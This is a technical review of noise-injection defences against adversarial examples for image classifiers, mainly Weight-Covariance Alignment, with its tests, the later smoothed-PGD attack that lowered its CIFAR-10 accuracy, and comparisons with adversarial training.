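A small example shows why the learner should avoid noise across the boundary. Suppose two classes differ only in their first feature, with averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the variance within each class is 0.1 for both features. A few unrepresentative examples shift the averages in the training data to (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The formula used earlier for Preble and colleagues' method gives the best linear classifier. The last column gives the change per feature that an attacker needs to push a typical example, at (1, 0), to the boundary.

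| Noise variance in each feature | Learned weights | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | (1, 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 1 and 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 0.1 and 1.9, mostly along the true boundary | (1, 0.05) | 0.95 |
| 1.9 and 0.1, mostly across it | (1, 5) | 0.17 |

Noise along the boundary makes the classifier ignore the misleading second feature. Noise across the boundary hides the useful feature, so the classifier relies on the misleading one. With enough examples, the estimated averages would be correct and all four rows would give weights of (1, 0). This fits another prediction in *The Role of Cortical Varibility in Supporting Few-shot Generalization*, that the best noise shrinks in every direction as the number of examples grows. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so it is far from the few-example setting that the theory describes.

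Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014), in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, fix each neuron's variance and ask which noise correlations let a reader recover the most information about a stimulus. They prove the sign rule, which Preble and colleagues also cite, that noise correlations with the opposite sign to the signal correlations always help. They also prove that other correlations can help. Suppose a change in the stimulus raises one neuron's response by 1 and another's by 0.2, and each has a noise variance of 1. Linear Fisher information, which measures how easily a linear reader can tell two similar stimuli apart, is 1.04 with independent noise and 7.4 at a correlation of −0.9. It dips to 1.00 at +0.2 but rises to 3.6 at +0.9, because the reader can subtract one response from the other and cancel most of the shared noise. Even in this simpler problem, with no attacker and no learning from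 few examples, the sign of the correlation doesn't determine whether it helps.

WCA can't keep learning and prediction apart, because it uses the same noise for both. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the penalty that independent noise in a network's layers adds to the training loss. Networks that they trained with the main part of this penalty, and no noise, followed almost the same course as networks trained with noise. If we extend their formula to correlated noise before a final layer with two classes, the penalty becomes:

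½ · p(1 − p) · wᵀΣw

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The classification loss therefore penalises the same wᵀΣw that WCA's extra term rewards. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) finds a similar penalty, weighted by the covariance of the alterations, for linear regression on randomly altered data. So ordinary training with noise turns the weights away from the noisiest directions, as in the example above.

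WCA's reward discourages that escape, but the network can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts p(1 − p) to about a ninth of its value. Camuto and colleagues found that noise produces larger margins. So training with noise across the boundary could make WCA more robust, if the margins grow faster than the attacker's influence on the features.

With more than two classes, WCA's noise may not cross the boundary. The boundary between classes i and j depends on the difference wᵢ − wⱼ, but WCA rewards variance along each weight vector separately. Take w₁ = (1, 0.5) and w₂ = (1, −0.5). If we put a total variance of 2 in the first feature, both rewarded quantities equal 2, the largest equal values possible with that total. But this noise changes both scores by the same amount, so it never changes which class scores higher. WCA's loss permits this solution,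 which would leave clean accuracy unchanged. Eustratiadis and colleagues don't report how much of their noise cancels this way.

Rumezhak and colleagues' certification method, RANCER, aims to put more noise where the loss curves most. For a linear classifier with two classes, the loss curves only along w, the direction across the boundary, so this rule puts more noise there, as WCA does. But the method then adjusts the variances to enlarge the certified region, which in the linear case favours less noise across the boundary. If an image lies a distance m from the boundary, and the noise has standard deviation s across it and t along it, the region extends m across and m · t/s along. With m = 0.5 and t = 1, reducing s from 1 to 0.5 doubles the region's extent along the boundary from 0.5 to 1.0 but leaves its extent across at 0.5. For a linear classifier, no choice of noise improves the guarantee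 in the direction where the image is most vulnerable.

The best evidence on which effect matters in practice comes from turning the noise off after training. *DIGN*, which adds independent noise to the input, reports 70.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with its noise on (and without its final image filter) but 37.4% with the noise off. The adversarially trained network it started from scored 47.0%. Most of PNI's networks were also less robust than their noise-free baselines with the noise off. In both cases, the measured gain depended on noise at prediction time.

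By contrast, WCA's accuracy under PGD fell only from 71.4% to 68.8% when Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged the class scores over ten draws. The noise enters just before a linear layer, so averaging ten draws is the same as cutting the noise variance to a tenth, which makes the bound about three times looser. They attribute the drop to a loss of regularisation, but averaging at prediction time can't undo what the network learned in training. The bound concerns only the randomness of predictions, which evidently contributes little to WCA's accuracy under attack. Nearly all of that accuracy must come from features the network learned while training with noise, or from the attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

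## Does correlated noise survive attacks built against it?

The hardest test of correlated noise came from the group that developed Weight-Covariance Alignment (WCA). In 2021, Eustratiadis and colleagues concluded that WCA's accuracy under attack did not result from misleading gradients. In 2022, they published a new attack that left WCA with 37.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 71.4% they had first reported. Some of the 2021 results had already given reason for doubt.

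### WCA's first tests

In 2021, the attack averaged 50 gradients at each PGD step, because Eustratiadis and colleagues had found that using more than about 40 made no difference. Without averaging, WCA scored 75.1%, so averaging over the noise lowered its score by less than four points.

However, the attack took only ten steps of ε/10 each, so a pixel value could move from its original level to the edge of the budget only if all ten steps went the same way. If the averaged gradient still had the wrong sign one time in five, the value would get 60% of the way on average. The results for undefended networks also suggest that the attack was weak. These networks kept 3.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23.5% on SVHN, whereas a thorough attack at this budget normally leaves almost none.

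Two further attacks were PGD with 100 random restarts and the black-box Square attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for budgets from 1/255 to 128/255.

| Network and attack | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCA, PGD | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 28.2% | 10.5% |
| WCA, Square | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 36.9% | 28.6% |
| Undefended, PGD | 45.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
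| Undefended, Square | 32.9% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 8/255, WCA kept 49.0% accuracy under Square and 71.2% under PGD. PGD is a white-box attack that uses the network's gradients, while Square is a black-box attack that uses only its outputs, so PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much, as it did on the undefended network at that budget. Square reduced WCA's accuracy by 22 points more, probably because the gradients PGD relied on were unreliable. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing robustness, screens models for a gap between the two kinds of attack, with a threshold of 15 points.

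The first row of the table is also odd. WCA lost 20 points at a budget of 1/255, then only 3.5 more as the budget grew sixteenfold. PGD seems to have succeeded on the easiest images at 1/255 and made almost no progress on the rest until the budget became very large. A wider network that Eustratiadis and colleagues tested shows the same plateau, with 80% accuracy at 1/255 and 70% at 16/255.

Square wasn't a good attack on WCA either. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey image. No classifier can then get more than 10% of CIFAR-10 right, since the ten classes are equally common, yet WCA kept 28.6% under Square. Square keeps a change only if it makes the output worse, so noise can easily stall it. If one noise draw happens to make the output much worse, later changes struggle to beat that result.

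At small budgets, though, Square may understate WCA's robustness. If an attacker stops at the first wrong answer, and the network errs by chance once in 1,000 predictions, 1,000 queries have a 63% chance of producing a "success" even if the attack has no effect. To rule this out, the tester has to classify the final images again with fresh noise, and the 2021 paper doesn't mention doing so.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks. If we take the two scores at 8/255 at face value and apply that rule, WCA's combined accuracy would be between 27% and 49%, depending on how many images both attacks broke.

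### Passing the checklist

Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested WCA against the five-point checklist for gradient masking that PNI had passed. One item is whether black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. They tested this with the One-Pixel attack, which changes a few pixels by any amount, rather than with Square. WCA kept 90.8% accuracy when the attack could change one pixel, so PGD, a white-box attack, seemed much stronger.

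The two attacks have different kinds of budget, so comparing them means little. Even so, the comparison doesn't clearly favour WCA, because accuracy fell to 64.3% with five pixels, lower than under PGD at 8/255 or 16/255. Square was the natural choice because it has the same kind of budget as PGD, and it would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Two other items were too easy to pass. To check whether random sampling finds adversarial examples, they took 100 images on which FGSM had fooled the network and tried 1,000 random perturbations on each. Accuracy was 98%. Most networks would do well on this test, because random changes hardly ever find adversarial examples in a space with thousands of dimensions. The other item is whether a larger budget makes the attack more successful. It does for WCA, but a yes-or-no answer leaves out the long plateau.

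A result outside the checklist is suspicious too. When WCA was combined with adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 70.4% to 70.7%, slightly lower than without adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to between 88.1% and 90.0%. The paper concludes that WCA doesn't need adversarial training. But PGD also generated the training images, so if the noise misled PGD, those images were weak adversarial examples and the network had little to learn from them.

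WCA kept most of its accuracy when its designers averaged ten predictions, so randomness in its predictions can't explain the high scores. Either WCA learned features that are hard to attack, or PGD failed to find the adversarial examples.

### An attack that smooths the loss

Eustratiadis and colleagues based their 2022 attack on the idea that some defences make the loss rugged, so its slope at one point is a poor guide to its shape nearby. They call this a form of gradient obfuscation, and some defences that use no randomness also cause it.

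EOT averages over the defender's noise but keeps the image fixed, so it finds the slope of the average loss at a single point. The new attack also averages over nearby images. If z is the defender's noise, the attacker tries to raise:

J(x) = E[ L(x + u, z) ], with u drawn from N(0, s²I)

The attacker adds u only to compute the gradient. Mathematicians call this kind of Gaussian blurring a Weierstrass transform.

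A one-dimensional example shows why blurring the loss can help an attacker. Suppose the network has no noise and its loss is x + 0.2 sin(20x). The loss rises overall, but its slope, 1 + 4 cos(20x), is negative at 42% of points. An attacker following the slope at one of those points would go the wrong way, and EOT couldn't help because the slope is already exact. Blurring with s = 0.1 makes the ripples about seven times smaller, so the slope becomes 1 + 0.54 cos(20x), which is positive everywhere.

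Applied to PGD, each step goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes 16 copies of the current image and adds different Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on normalised pixel values.
2. The attacker runs the network 16 times on every copy, with fresh defence noise each time, and computes the gradient for each run.
3. The attacker averages the 256 gradients and moves each pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of the average's sign.
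4. If the new image is outside the budget, the attacker projects it back.

The attacked image has to stay within the budget, but the noisy copies don't. If s is too small, the copies are nearly identical and nothing gets smoothed, but if it is too large, they have too little in common with the image to give useful gradients.

When a defence adds Gaussian noise to the input, EOT already averages over nearby images, so smoothing only widens that average. This applies to *DIGN*, which adds independent noise before any other processing. Smoothing adds averaging over nearby images that EOT doesn't provide when the noise is inside the network, as in PNI, Learn2Perturb, SE-SNN and WCA.

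### What was left of the defences

Eustratiadis and colleagues tested all four on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. WCA is the only one with correlated noise.

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

The extra attack steps caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy for Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN. Learn2Perturb had kept 53.3% accuracy when Jeddi and colleagues averaged gradients, but if their attack took the usual seven steps, it was probably too short to reveal the weakness.

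By contrast, WCA's accuracy fell only three points when the attack grew from 10 steps to 100, then 21 more when the attacker smoothed the loss. A researcher who kept adding steps to plain PGD would have seen accuracy level off near 59% and might have concluded that the attack had converged.

On CIFAR-100, WCA's accuracy was 10.8% under the smoothed attack, compared with 42.7% under PGD in the 2021 paper. Smoothing also strengthened the black-box attack ZOO and two attacks that use momentum, although ZOO gained slightly less and needed more queries.

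WCA's accuracy under ten-step PGD was 61.7% in 2022, almost ten points lower than in 2021. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained all the noisy networks and warn that their scores may not match the originals. Larger steps may also have contributed. The step size rose from about 0.003 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022, so the attack could cross the whole budget in a few steps. The scores of 49.4% for PNI and 56.1% for Learn2Perturb are identical to those Jeddi and colleagues published in 2020. They may come from the original networks, in which case the fall from 10 to 100 steps partly reflects the retraining.

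PNI's final score of 13.7% is surprisingly low for a defence that includes adversarial training. It fits Popovic and colleagues' finding that PNI makes adversarial training less effective, although they measured a much smaller drop.

### Is it the smoothing or the extra computation?

A separate test with ten steps compared the two kinds of averaging. The numbers in brackets are gradients per step.

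| Averaging | PNI | Learn2Perturb | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (1) | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| EOT only (16) | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Smoothing only (16) | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both (256) | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that EOT deals with random gradients and smoothing deals with the rugged loss. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The defence normally draws new noise for every copy of the image, so smoothing alone also averages over that noise. With 16 gradients each, smoothing did no better than EOT on three of the defences and slightly worse on WCA. Combining the two did much better, but used 16 times as many gradients.

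They checked that 32 samples of one kind couldn't match the combination, but 32 is only an eighth of the 256 gradients the combination used. A fairer test would give EOT all 256 at a single point. For WCA, the 2021 finding that averaging stops helping at about 40 draws suggests that even 256 wouldn't be enough, though the 2021 attack took much smaller steps. For PNI and SE-SNN, the extra computation could explain most of the gain.

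This doubt about why the attack works doesn't make the defences any more robust, because an adversarial example counts against a defence however it was found. If the defence fails on these images under fresh noise, its true robust accuracy is at most the score in the table.

Under the strongest attack, WCA still kept about twice the accuracy of the next-best defence, Learn2Perturb. We can't credit this to correlation, because the four defences differ in where they add noise and how they train, and the 2022 tests don't include the version of WCA with diagonal covariance. In 2021, full covariance beat diagonal covariance by 15.5 points under PGD. Smoothing then lowered the full version's accuracy by 21 points, so the original advantage may have come largely from PGD failing to find adversarial examples.

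### A simpler attack on WCA

WCA's design allows a more direct attack than either kind of averaging. With two classes, an attacker loses nothing by preparing the attack with the noise switched off, and much the same is true with ten. The noise enters just before the final linear layer and averages to zero, so the average class scores are exactly W f(x) + b, which an attacker can compute in a single noise-free pass. The noise doesn't depend on the image, so the chance that a wrong class j outscores the correct class y is:

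Φ( gap / √( (wⱼ − w_y)ᵀ Σ (wⱼ − w_y) ) ), where gap = (wⱼ − w_y)ᵀ f(x) + bⱼ − b_y

Because the denominator is the same for every image, an attacker who widens the noise-free gap always raises this chance. The attacker can try each of the nine wrong classes in turn, and is then attacking an ordinary deterministic network, against which AutoAttack would also work. The final images still have to go through the noisy network, but an image with a wide enough gap would fool it under most draws of the noise.

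The attacks in both papers averaged over the noise instead, so 37.6% may still be too high. Attacking a deterministic target would also help to separate the two explanations for the plateau. If accuracy stayed high with the noise off, either f would be robust or something other than the noise would be hiding its weaknesses. Very confident predictions could do that, because they make the usual loss almost flat. Attacking the gap between raw scores largely avoids this problem, and was one of the changes that helped Sitawarin and colleagues break their own randomised defence.

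### Long attacks on Coloured Noise Injection

Coloured Noise Injection (CNI), the correlated version of PNI, has had much less testing. The 2022 smoothing experiments didn't include it, so the evidence comes from its designers, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues. They tested each network with as many PGD steps as they had used to train it, which meant seven for ResNet-20. When they increased the number of steps, accuracy fell from 48.8% and levelled off at about 33%. With a perturbation budget of 24/255, accuracy was below chance.

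They took these results to confirm that the noise makes the network truly more robust. But as with PNI, random gradients and a fixed step size would produce the same plateau. Failure at a large budget rules out only the crudest kind of gradient masking. They don't report averaging gradients over noise draws, though the method was already two years old and Jeddi and colleagues applied it to PNI in the same year.

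The plateau of 33% is also lower than the 39.1% that adversarial training alone achieved under seven steps. The adversarially trained network would lose some accuracy under a longer attack too, but the CNI paper doesn't report how much, so it's unclear whether CNI kept an advantage. The transfer test gives some reason to doubt that it did. In that test, the attacker prepared the images on a second CNI network, with and without some form of smoothing, and adversarial training alone did better than CNI by almost five points.

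### The 2026 experiments with measured noise

Preble and colleagues measured how attacks shift a layer's activations and added noise with the same covariance. They used standard attacks from a software library, and they don't mention averaging gradients either. One of these attacks, AutoPGD, may be especially vulnerable to noise. It shortens its steps when the loss stops improving and goes back to the best image found so far, so one noise draw that happens to raise the loss can make it shorten its steps too early or return to the wrong image.

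Their results don't show WCA's clearest warning sign, though. AutoPGD and PGD did far more damage than Square, as white-box attacks should.

It isn't clear which network they attacked. They say they tested the noisy networks by "delivering manipulated images from the test set", and they calculated the noise from the responses of a noise-free base network. If they also used the base network to create the manipulated images, the experiment measured how well attacks transfer from it to the noisy networks. Attacks designed against the noisy networks themselves could be considerably more effective.

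Even under these attacks, adversarial training beat full-covariance noise, by 17 points under PGD at a budget of 0.1. Averaging gradients would probably widen the gap, because only the noisy network has noise to average out, though a stronger attack could also lower the adversarially trained network's score. For this comparison, 80% of the adversarially trained network's training images were adversarial. Versions trained on fewer adversarial images were less robust but more accurate on clean ones. Preble and colleagues didn't make the same comparison for their vision transformer.

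### Compared with adversarial training today

WCA's remaining 37.6% is far better than the 0% of an undefended network, and was achieved without adversarial training. But it is well below what adversarial training provides at the same budget. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, scores models under AutoAttack, and Bunzel calculated the averages for its 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. An 18-layer network from *MeanSparse* (2024) is another useful comparison because WCA's original tests used a network of the same depth.

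| Model | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCA | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps | 93.2% (in 2021) | 37.6% |
| Fast adversarial training, leaderboard model | AutoAttack | – | 43.21% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | PGD, 50 steps | – | 51.56% |
| Average of the 98 leaderboard models | AutoAttack | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| Most robust leaderboard model | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% |

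The attacks differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. Smoothing might also lower the scores of the adversarially trained models, but probably not by much, since Eustratiadis and colleagues presented loss plots for nine of the leaderboard's best models as examples of how a smooth loss should look. On CIFAR-100, the 38 leaderboard models average 32.12%, about three times WCA's 10.8%.

Training WCA lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, whereas Bunzel estimates that adversarial training lowers it by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture. WCA might therefore suit someone who cares mostly about clean accuracy and lacks the resources for adversarial training. The most robust leaderboard model has slightly higher clean accuracy than WCA and twice its robust accuracy, though it is a far larger network.

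That model combines adversarial training with MeanSparse, a step added after training to remove small variations in the network's features. Like noise, this step could mask gradients, so its designers built an attack that bypasses it and tested that attack on the 18-layer network in the table. At two strengths of the defence, the network's worst scores under any of their attacks were 53.56% and 55.26%, compared with 51.56% without MeanSparse. The gain is only two to four points, but it is over adversarial training and was measured with an attack designed for the defence. WCA's published gains are over an undefended network, and CNI's gain over adversarial training comes from attacks that didn't average out its noise.
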